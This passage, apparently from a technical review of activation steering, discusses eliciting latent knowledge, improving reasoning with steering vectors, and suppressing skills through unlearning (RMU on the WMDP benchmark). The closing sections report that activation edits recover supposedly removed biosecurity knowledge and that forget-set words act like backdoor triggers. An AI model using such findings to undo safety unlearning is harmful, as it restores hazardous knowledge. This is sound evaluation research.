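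They then copied activations from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers, and let the model finish. This recovered the first token of the right answer in 56% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Copying from a successful run on a different question recovered it in at most 12%. So by that depth, the failing run already lacked support for the right answer that was present in the successful run. The model had the knowledge in its weights, but a poor prompt had brought too little of it into the activations.

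In other failures, the activations contain the right answer, but the model gives a different one. Of all the questions that the models got wrong, Ruscio and Thompson's trained probe picked out the right first token from plausible alternatives for 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer case. When the model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a probe on the last layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

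Such counts can mislead when the probe is weak. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compares models' judgments of whether a proposed answer is valid with a probe's. In 32.0% of the samples the probe was right and the model wrong, which the paper calls a failure to externalise knowledge. In another 18.0% both were wrong. The model was therefore wrong on 50% of the samples, and random guessing would have been right on half of those, or 25% of the total. Most of the 32.0% could be due to chance rather than any knowledge inside the model.

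Even when the answer is available, the model may need more than one edit to produce it. When Ruscio and Thompson applied their edit towards the right answer while the model was writing, the model usually got the first token right, but it got the full answer right in only 31% to 38% of the failures.

### A model that never learned the subject

Calderon and colleagues tried to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones without looking inside the model. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original text leading up to each fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model could then supply it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the text. They then asked four questions without the text, two in each direction, and counted the fact as known only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

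GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them when answering immediately. When models could reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not directly know. Larger models stored more of the facts, so a wrong answer from a small model is more likely to mean that it lacks the fact. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how often recall fails, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly.

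If a fact is missing from a model's weights, neither a better prompt nor amplifying the model's existing features can retrieve it. Training can add the fact, which makes it hard to tell whether a gain after training comes from new knowledge or from better access to what the model already knew. The two can be separated fairly cleanly for unrelated facts, such as people's birthplaces. Learning one person's birthplace does not reveal another's, so if training on some people improves the answers about others, it has probably improved access to facts the model already had. In chess or mathematics, a lesson from one problem can help with the next, so better results on new problems could come from either source.

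## Raising performance on reasoning tasks

When a steering vector raises a model's score on mathematics or logic problems, it may have added an ability, brought out one the model already had, or only corrected the form of the answer. For example, a model might get a product wrong when it answers immediately but right when it writes down the intermediate steps. If a better prompt or a different opening word gives the same gain, the vector probably did little more than correct the form. If the gain comes from a vector that wasn't trained on right answers, the model almost certainly had the ability beforehand. Added ability is the hardest to establish, because one must show that the unsteered model could not have solved the problems with any prompt or in many attempts.

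### An early result from one arithmetic problem

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for steering vectors without deciding in advance what they should do. Using a single prompt and Qwen-1.8B-Base, a small open model, they trained 32 vectors of fixed length at an early layer, each from a different random starting point, to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Random vectors of the same length usually just rephrased the model's output, so Mack and Turner reasoned that a vector with a large effect must point in a direction that the later layers use.

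The prompt showed the model one solved problem, with a = 6+2 and b = 3+7, gave the product as 80 without any working, and then posed a new problem of the same kind. This example led the model to answer immediately, and it got only 11% of the test problems right. Seven of the 32 vectors made the model write out its working (chain of thought), and one of these raised accuracy to 63%. Given a = 5+6 and b = 2+7, the steered model first answered 80, then worked out that 11 × 9 = 99.

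The training did not reward right answers, so the vector is very unlikely to have taught the model to multiply. Working in steps helps because the model can read the sums 11 and 9 from its own text instead of computing everything before it writes the first digit. The vector therefore drew out an existing ability by changing the form of the answer. The size of the gain is less informative, because the prompt had discouraged the model from showing its working, and the scoring accepted any answer that contained the right product in one of three phrasings, even after a wrong first guess. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since many newer models write out their reasoning without being asked.

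### Contrasting successful reasoning with failure

Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, tried to find a direction for reasoning itself. For the positive side of the contrast, they used problems the model had solved. For the negative side, they first asked the model to give wrong answers, but dropped this idea because following such an instruction may itself take good reasoning. They then tried problems the model had got wrong, though an answer can be reasonable without being the expected one. As a third option, they used strings of 75 random characters.

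They recorded the activations at the last token of each example and computed the vector from the differences between positive and negative examples. In most experiments, they used the direction along which these differences varied most and added it at the middle layer.

Højer and colleagues tested two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They describe the gains as slight. The Pythia models were too weak for the harder tasks, so they used Mistral-7B-Instruct instead. One was a deduction task from the bAbI collection, in which the model reads that mice are afraid of wolves and that Gertrude is a mouse, and must say what Gertrude fears. The other was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Mistral improved on both, but the paper shows the gains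 only as curves, without exact numbers. On GSM8K, the gain came from subtracting the vector. The GSM8K curve was jagged, so its peak may overstate the true improvement.

In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the model has to find the total. Unsteered, Mistral added 2 and 1/2 and answered 2.5. Steered at a strength of −2.6, it wrote the same text until it mentioned the white fibre, then added that this "is 1 bolt" and correctly answered 3. The model can obviously halve 2, so steering here made it write down a step it had skipped. On another problem, which it had solved correctly unsteered, a strength of +3 led it to calculate 180 − 0.3 × 180 as 120 instead of 126 and give a wrong answer.

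A vector made from bAbI raised accuracy on GSM8K almost exactly as much as GSM8K's own vector did, and a GSM8K vector also improved performance on bAbI, so the vectors cannot depend on facts about either task. Højer and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture part of how the model processes reasoning problems in general. But vectors could also transfer if they changed something broader, such as how carefully the model follows the text. The random-character contrast worked better than no contrast, but it mostly separates ordinary questions from gibberish. A gain from it is therefore weak evidence for a direction specific to reasoning. On bAbI, the model became slightly less certain of its answers as its accuracy rose, although Højer and colleagues had expected it to become more certain.

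They also note that a vector built from a model's own activations cannot be expected to help with a task the model can't adequately solve. The method is therefore suited to drawing out ability the model already has.

### Training a vector by rewarding right answers

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors. The model writes 16 answers to each mathematics problem, and a program checks whether each final answer is right. The training then gives every answer an advantage:

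advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 answers

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training changes the vector to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the problem has no effect on the vector. Training can therefore use only problems the model already solves occasionally, although the model may start to solve more of them as the vector improves.

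The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on six benchmarks. The second row uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. All other rows use sampling, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

| Setting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No vector, sampling | 14.3% |
| No vector, greedy decoding | 24.8% |
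| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9% |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% |
| Full training of the weights | 43.8% |

The last-layer vector closed 15.1 points (51%) of the 29.5-point gap between the sampled model and full training. But greedy decoding alone gained 10.5 points without training, so a large part of that gap comes from the randomness of sampling. Measured from the greedy score, the same vector closed only 24% of the remaining gap.

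No later layer processes the last layer's output, so a vector added there can only make some tokens more probable and others less. Sinii and colleagues compared the vector with the directions that the model uses to score each token, and the closest match was the direction for "To". Across 1,000 problems, the vector's largest effect was also to make "To" more probable as the first word of the answer. When they left out the vector and started every answer with "To", accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

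The last-layer vector therefore mostly learned a way to begin an answer. Presumably an answer that opens with "To find the area" tends to continue with a method more often than one that opens with a number. When its answer started with "To", the unsteered model scored about 35% with greedy decoding, higher than the last-layer vector achieved with sampling. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step". The last-layer vector helped that model less, and with greedy decoding, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than the vector.

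The vector at the second-to-last layer improved performance more because one layer remained to process it. To find out how, Sinii and colleagues added it at different points inside that final layer. When they skipped the layer, the gain fell to about that of the last-layer vector. When they skipped only attention and let the feed-forward part process the vector, Qwen kept more than half of the gain. The vector did not work by changing which earlier tokens the model attended to. It made "To" more probable as the first word, and later in the answer it made words such as "calculations" more probable relative to "solution". Sinii and colleagues suggest that this may stop the model from ending too early. The vector also raised the probability of line breaks and the marks that begin Python comments, which often come before a calculation.

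The effects of the vectors at earlier layers are less clear. Sinii and colleagues found evidence that vectors at different layers do not all do the same thing. As the change caused by an early vector passed through the model, it became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. At the final layer, however, vectors from most of the earlier layers shifted the activations in similar directions, so they may produce a similar result in different ways.

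Vectors in the middle layers are the best candidates for added ability, because they gain the most and nobody has reduced their effect to a few favoured words. Even so, full training gained only a few points more, and the reward could only reinforce answers that the model had produced itself. One test would be to sample the unsteered model many times. If it solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then k attempts include at least one success with probability

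1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. If a steered model regularly solved problems that the unsteered model failed in hundreds of attempts, the vector would probably have added an ability the model lacked. The test is less informative when the answer is a small whole number, because one of many attempts may be a lucky guess.

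### Moving vectors between related models

Sinii and colleagues also took vectors trained for all layers of one model and inserted them into another of the same size and family. They compared general base models, versions trained to follow instructions, and versions specialised in mathematics. The table gives each gain as a percentage of what the receiving model gained from its own vectors. A negative figure means accuracy fell.

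| Model receiving the vectors | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | own vectors | 38% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 94% | own vectors | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B maths | 36% | 21% | own vectors |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | own vectors | 36% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 55% | own vectors | −34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B maths | 32% | 5% | own vectors |
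| Llama-3.1-8B base | own vectors | 28% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 74% | own vectors | not tested |

Vectors from a base model always worked better in the instruct version than the instruct version's vectors worked in the base model. Someone could therefore train vectors once on a base model and reuse them in models derived from it, though the result would be hard to predict. Vectors from the 7B mathematics model gave the base model 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but they made the instruct model worse.

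The transfers suggest that further training largely preserves the directions the vectors act on. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports transfer, using vectors taken from the model's own reasoning. Some methods locate a reasoning behaviour by searching a model's text for keywords, but in 93.3% of the places found this way, the behaviour did not consistently return when the model wrote the continuation again. With vectors built only from the places where it did, the model scored 78.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, which was 5% better than with SEAL, an earlier steering method. The same vectors also beat SEAL by 5% and 6% in two related models.

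### Steering base models with help from reasoning models

A fixed vector shifts the model's activations in the same way throughout an answer, but the model may need to set up an equation at one point and check a result at another. Venhoff and colleagues therefore built a separate vector for each kind of reasoning step and used a reasoning-trained model to determine when to apply each one. They wanted to find out what a reasoning-trained model learns that its base model lacks.

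They first had the reasoning-trained model answer thousands of questions from many subjects, and averaged its activations over each sentence. A very small sparse autoencoder sorted the sentences into categories, usually between 5 and 15. A language model then named each category from examples, with names such as "Applying Known Formulas". For one model, a person who had not seen these names labelled the 15 categories. Eight of the labels matched the names exactly, and six matched partly.

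Next, they fed the reasoning-trained model's text through the base model and marked every token where the two models predicted different continuations. The autoencoder sorted these tokens into categories. For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning-trained model's token, along with a small network that set the steering strength.

In the finished hybrid, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If they agree, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the autoencoder identifies the category from the reasoning-trained model's activations, the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model generates the token.

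Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. In four pairs, the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, and the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap on average while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Other reasoning models were trained by distillation, which means fine-tuning on reasoning text written by a stronger model. For these, they report an average recovery of about 11%, although the hybrids steered more tokens (12% to 24%). The 11% appears to include QwQ-32B, which was trained first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. The four purely distilled pairs average 8.5%.

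Three of the pairs share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes for a cleaner comparison. These are their scores on MATH-500:

| Reasoning-trained model | Training | Base alone | Hybrid | Reasoning-trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
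| QwQ-32B | Examples, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches it new ones. This fits how the two kinds of training work, since reinforcement learning rewards answers the model wrote itself, whereas distillation can train it on steps it would never have written. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could also come from their method, because a single vector per category may be too simple to capture what distillation teaches.

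Part of what the hybrid recovered with the 32B model may also have been available from a better prompt. The 32B base model scored 61.1% on MATH-500, below the 7B base model's 63.9%, and was also slightly behind on GSM8K. A model more than four times the size is unlikely to be worse at grade-school mathematics, so the prompt probably drew out less of the larger model's ability.

### What the second model contributes

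The hybrid needs the reasoning-trained model at every token, both to detect disagreements and to choose the category. It is therefore a poor way to upgrade a base model, because anyone able to run the hybrid could run the reasoning-trained model alone and get a better score in nearly every case. A hybrid score of 81.8% also does not show that the base model could reach that score with vectors alone, because both models contributed to it.

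Venhoff and colleagues measured what each part contributed by replacing the parts one at a time in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, those with 1.5 and 32 billion weights. The full hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500.

| Change to the hybrid | 1.5B and 32B pairs |
|---|---|
| Category chosen at random | 20% to 28% recovered |
| Positions chosen at random | −8% and 28% recovered |
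| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% recovered |

The learned vectors are therefore essential, and so is applying the right one. But even a randomly chosen learned vector helps if the hybrid applies it where the models' outputs differ. At those places, the base model is about to depart from what a better model would write, and it could not detect this by itself.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors, applied to so few tokens, cannot carry enough information to dictate the answers. This is plausible, but counting steered tokens cannot establish it. If the hybrid steers 50 tokens in a solution and picks one of 15 categories each time, its choices could carry up to 50 × log₂ 15, or about 195 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only about 10. Nothing suggests that the hybrid passes answers in this way, and the vectors correspond to general kinds of reasoning step.

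The base model could probably already perform many of the individual steps, with the reasoning-trained model determining when to take them. To show that the base model could do both alone, someone would have to replace the reasoning-trained model with a trigger that uses only the base model's activations.

### Steering compared with a good prompt

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with asking the model to reason. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features whose activity differed between prompts requesting step-by-step reasoning and prompts requesting a direct answer. They kept features that raised accuracy on training problems from GSM8K, then steered the model only as it generated the first token of its answer. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, has 70 billion weights.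 The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test problems.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 84.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
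| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 96.5% |

Steering improved performance greatly over the direct prompt, but in five of the six models the chain-of-thought prompt did better. In the 70B model, steering recovered 85% of the difference between the two prompts, and adding it to the chain-of-thought prompt gained only 0.4 points. The gain over the direct prompt therefore came almost entirely from reasoning that the chain-of-thought prompt would also have produced. Two smaller models gained nearly 5 points when steering was added to the chain-of-thought prompt, so the prompt alone had not brought out everything they could do.

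Steering did save text. The steered 70B model wrote 53 tokens per answer on average, compared with 268 after the chain-of-thought prompt.

The gains mostly did not extend to GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. Steering raised the 70B model's score from 41.9% to 44.9% and the 12B model's by one point, but lowered the scores of the other four models. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the 70B model scored 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its answers averaged 495 tokens, and those of the two Qwen models averaged close to 512. A length limit probably cut off many answers before the model had chosen an option. If so, these results are weak evidence about whether longer reasoning helps on GPQA.

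Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, used a stronger starting point, since their unsteered models already reasoned step by step. They gave each model the same proofs in English and in logical symbols, and looked for 32 directions in which the activations for the two versions varied together. These directions should capture the logic of a proof and leave out its wording. At each token of the answer, they then strengthened the part of the activation that lay along these directions:

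h' = h + λ‖h‖ × Ph / ‖Ph‖

Ph is the part of h within the 32 directions, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. With λ = 0.1, the edit moves the activation by a tenth of its length. Unlike a fixed vector, the edit changes direction depending on what the model is processing.

Across five models and four logic benchmarks, steering raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11 points. Fang and colleagues also tested a prompt with three solved examples. Accuracy was higher with this prompt than with steering in 11 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs, lower in 8 and equal in one. Averaged over all 20, accuracy was 56.0% without steering, 60.3% with it and 62.4% with the examples. On one benchmark, however, the examples lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 51.2% to 42.4%, while steering raised it to 53.7%.

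Some of the gain from steering may come from changes in the form of the answer. Fang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model had not finished within 1,024 tokens, so steering could raise a model's score by making it finish sooner. The steered models also used words such as "since" and "so" more often, and words such as "think" and "assume" less often.

### Steering compared with more attempts

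Another way to improve a model's answers is self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common final answer. Fang and colleagues tried this with three answers per problem. Steering did better in 14 of the 20 combinations and averaged 60.3%, compared with 59.1% for self-consistency. Self-consistency also requires the model to write three full answers, while steering slowed generation by less than 2%, from 179 to 176 tokens per second, in the one setting they timed.

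On one benchmark, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 72.4% to 74.6% when the prompt included three examples, and from 79.0% to 81.0% when the answer was chosen by voting across several attempts. The gains partly add up, so steering did more there than reproduce the effect of a better prompt or more attempts.

*Nudging Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar comparison for models that answer spoken questions. Steering and three-answer voting each used three passes through the model, because computing a steering vector for each question took two extra passes. Steering was more accurate in three of the four models. Vectors made only from written text also improved the answers to spoken questions.

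However, three votes are few, and more might close the gap of about one point. Unlike voting, the steering method of Fang and colleagues needs solved problems to find its directions and to choose a layer and strength. Steering is therefore most attractive to someone who will run many similar problems, since the same preparation serves all of them.

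## Lowering performance: removing one skill or damaging the whole model

Making a model worse is easy. In experiments by Venhoff and colleagues, even steering with random vectors lowered mathematics scores below those of the unsteered models. Making a model worse at only one thing, called selective suppression, is harder. Developers need it to remove dangerous knowledge of viruses or to limit a single skill in a commercial model.

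### Three measurements

Selective suppression must lower the target skill while leaving the model's other skills and fluency intact. A tester has to measure all three under the same intervention. The invented scores below are for a model tested with three vectors meant to suppress chemistry, on four-option questions where guessing gives 25%.

| Invented example | Chemistry | History | Fluency (0 to 2) |
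|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 80% | 78% | 1.9 |
| Vector A | 35% | 77% | 1.9 |
| Vector B | 35% | 38% | 1.7 |
| Vector C | 35% | 75% | 0.3 |

A chemistry test alone would not distinguish the three vectors, but only vector A is selective. Vector B makes the model worse at answering questions in general, and vector C ruins its writing. The history score holds up under vector C because a multiple-choice test often compares only the probabilities of four letters, and the correct letter can remain the most probable even when the model's longer text is incoherent.

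Which other skills are tested also matters. A vector meant to remove chemistry could leave history intact, because the two have little in common, and still remove most of biology. A demanding test therefore includes the skills most similar to the target.

### Steering against code and against Python

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made an early attempt to suppress a broad skill by steering in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They ran Llama 2-7B-Chat on 5,000 samples each of ordinary text, code in many languages, and Python alone, and averaged the last-token activations for each type. To steer against coding, they added the text average and subtracted the code average. To steer against Python, they subtracted the Python average instead.

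They measured how often the model's most probable next token was correct, on 500,000 tokens of text and 500,000 of code, and divided each score by the unsteered model's. As a control, they shuffled the numbers within each vector, which keeps its length but changes its direction.

With the vector against coding applied at small strengths, the model lost 10% of its accuracy on code and 3% of its accuracy on text. At a larger strength at layer 15, it lost 40% on code and 20% on text. The loss on code was more than three times the loss on text at small strengths, but only twice at the larger one. The shuffled vectors did about as well as the real vectors at the worse layers, so part of the effect at those layers may not depend on the vector's direction. At layer 0, steering against code unexpectedly made the model better at code. An earlier method that permanently removes selected parts of the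 network was much more selective than steering.

The vector for Python gave about the same trade-off as the vector for coding in general. Van der Weij and colleagues had expected Python to be easier to suppress, because a broad skill may combine many narrow ones that share no single direction. They considered two explanations. Both vectors may distort the model to the same degree, but this seems less likely because the Python activations at layer 15 were less spread out than those for general code. Alternatively, Python may have made up much of the code Llama 2 was trained on, so that the two vectors represent nearly the same thing. The researchers could not check this because Meta has not published the training data.

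The experiment's design suggests a simpler reason. Both vectors contrast code with ordinary text, and the Python test compared losses on Python with losses on ordinary text but not with losses on other programming languages. A vector that suppressed every programming language equally would pass that test. Showing that Python can be suppressed on its own would require a vector that contrasts Python with other programming languages, and a check that the model can still predict those languages.

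It is also uncertain how much coding skill the model lost. A vector that points from code towards prose may make the model more likely to predict prose, which would lower its accuracy on code even if it could still program. Van der Weij and colleagues say it is unclear whether a 20% fall in next-token accuracy would make a model with dangerous coding ability any safer. Running programs written by the steered model would be a better test.

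### Side effects across 23 methods

In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues published *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, an evaluation suite that measures how much steering harms everything other than its target. They tested 23 methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most of the methods were forms of activation steering, and the rest were two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. They used the methods to try to make the models mention a given concept, with up to 500 concepts per method. They did not try to suppress a skill, so the suite is relevant to the second and third measurements but not the first.

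The suite has 15 measures. One scores how clearly the concept appears in the answer, from 0 to 2. Eleven track side effects: the fluency of the answers, their relevance to the question, general knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, obedience to exact instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The remaining three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues express each loss as a share of the measure's full range and take the average:

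combined side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

A value of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the range, though gains on some measures can offset losses on others.

Stronger steering generally made the concept appear more clearly and increased the combined side effect. At low strength, however, some vectors slightly improved a score unrelated to the concept. One of the most effective methods learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength at each token. On the 9B model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points with a combined side effect of 0.12. Methods that compute a direction from activations, such as difference of means, mostly did more damage than methods that train the vector for the same increase in concept expression.

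No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a detailed written prompt without also causing more side effects. This result depended little on how the eleven measures were weighted. When Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, the prompt remained unbeaten in over 99.8% of them on both models. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few measures, the share was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. However, prompts may compare less well with steering when the aim is to lower performance. O3-mini's mathematics score hardly changed when Srivatsa and colleagues told it to answer as an average fourth-grader.

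Side effects also grew when the vectors were used in other languages. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples and tested them on questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, the difference-of-means vector raised concept expression by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages. But the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. A developer who checks a vector only in English could underestimate the damage it does in other languages.

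### What perplexity measures

Perplexity is a more sensitive measure than a test score because it registers every change in the probabilities, including those too small to alter an answer. For a given text, it is

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token | text before it))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.25, its perplexity on that text is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If steering lowers each probability to 0.20, the perplexity rises to 5.

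The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so a vector that makes some text more probable must make other text less probable. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* with a sparse autoencoder feature for French in Gemma-2-2B. In a random set of texts, steering with the feature helped the model most on a passage in French and hurt it most on one in Dutch.

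They then built vectors for personality traits, political bias and properties such as honesty, and applied them to Llama 3 8B at a strength of 1, a tenth of the largest strength they used. Perplexity rose on almost all topics, including those unrelated to the vector. They conclude that even weak steering harms the model.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Hao and colleagues measured perplexity on the unsteered model's own answers, so almost any change in what the model would say counts as a loss, even if the new answer is no worse. They note that their measure approximates a standard distance between the steered and unsteered models' predictions, which is never negative. The result does show that the vectors changed the model's answers well beyond their targets.

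The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, are better evidence of harm. At a strength of 2, vectors built from a single example lowered the 8B model's score by 31% and the 70B model's by 60%. Vectors built from 55 examples raised the 8B model's score by 3% and lowered the 70B model's by 7%. Averaging over more examples presumably prevents much of the damage by removing much of what is incidental to each example.

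These figures contradict another conclusion by Hao and colleagues, that larger models resist damage better. They based it on coherence grades, which fell more slowly for the 70B model as the strength rose. But the grader was Llama 3 70B, so it was grading its own text. The same strength may also alter the two models' activations by different amounts, since the vectors were not scaled to a common length.

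### Training a model to lose a topic

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model to disrupt its own activations whenever a chosen topic comes up. Unlike a steering vector, which stops working when the operator removes it, RMU stores the change in the model's weights. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

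RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the topic to be removed, such as research papers on dangerous biology. The retain set covers ordinary material, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles. Before training, the experimenter draws a random vector u of length 1 and picks a large number c. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce two quantities at a chosen layer:

forget loss = average of ‖h(new) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set

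retain loss = average of ‖h(new) − h(old)‖² over the tokens of the retain set

total loss = forget loss + β × retain loss

Here h(old) is the original model's activation and h(new) is the activation of the model being trained. The forget loss is zero when every token of dangerous text produces the same long, meaningless vector. The retain loss is zero when ordinary text produces the same activations as before. β sets the balance between the two losses. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

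RMU uses the general damage that a random vector does, but confines it to one topic. The vector's direction has nothing to do with biology, so the selectivity comes from when the disruption happens. Li and colleagues suggest that RMU works because later layers have trouble processing unusually long activation vectors.

The table shows the main results and, for the smallest model, the results of two older unlearning methods, SSD and SCRUB. MT-Bench measures the quality of multi-turn conversations.

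| Model | Cybersecurity questions | Biosecurity questions | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% | 63.7% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B with SSD | 35.0% | 50.2% | 40.7% | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B with SCRUB | 39.3% | 43.8% | 51.2% | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 28.2% | 31.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B with RMU | 29.0% | 30.7% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
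| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% | 74.8% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B with RMU | 30.8% | 34.0% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

Like the invented vector B, SSD lowered the model's MMLU score more than its biosecurity score. SCRUB, like vector C, preserved most of the MMLU score but severely damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation. RMU removed 82% to 89% of each model's margin above chance on the biosecurity questions and lowered its MMLU score by one or two points.

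The MMLU average understates the loss on subjects close to the removed knowledge. Scores on college biology and college computer science held up, but those on virology and computer security, which are also MMLU subjects, fell sharply. Li and colleagues say that RMU unlearned too much because the Wikipedia text used as the retain set could not teach the model to separate harmful knowledge from related harmless knowledge. They had collected harmless text on biology and computing to teach this distinction, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because similar text retaught the model some of the removed knowledge.

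### Whether the knowledge is gone

The Center for AI Safety wrote on its web page for *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", though the page describes an earlier version of the method. Li and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence for removal. Linear probes trained on the activations of RMU models answered the questions only slightly better than chance. An automated search found prompts that extracted an answer from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. But that search covered only two questions, and Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers.

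The probes' failure is only limited evidence that RMU removed the facts, because probes read activations, and RMU trained the model to scramble those. The facts could still be in the weights of the layers that RMU left unchanged. In Ruscio and Thompson's models, too, a known fact stayed in the weights when a careless prompt kept it out of the activations.

Later tests suggest that much of the knowledge remains. The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that editing the activations of RMU models substantially raised their accuracy on the biosecurity questions. MMLU scores stayed flat, so the edit had not made the models better at tests in general, and control edits produced no significant recovery. Such an edit is too simple to contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the models must have kept at least the knowledge that came back. Recovery varied among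 other unlearning methods, and the tests did not confirm any for some of them. Another post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, makes the same criticism in its title.

RMU may still be useful against customers who can only send text. It offers much less protection against someone who can edit the model's activations or weights, so a low benchmark score is not enough to treat a model as safe to release openly.

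### Side effects of misdirection

RMU models can also fail on questions unrelated to the removed topic. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single word from the forget set can make a model misbehave when it appears in a harmless question. A question about the history of vaccination, for instance, might contain such a word. General benchmarks can miss the problem if few of their questions contain these words. The paper compares the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. It proposes adding random noise during training to make the model less sensitive to forget-set words.

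The choice of target vector can change a model's behavior outside the forget set. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with a vector for truthfulness in two 7B models. Training still suppressed the target knowledge, but it also raised the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This side effect was welcome and predictable from the choice of vector, but a random vector may have side effects that nobody thinks to test for.

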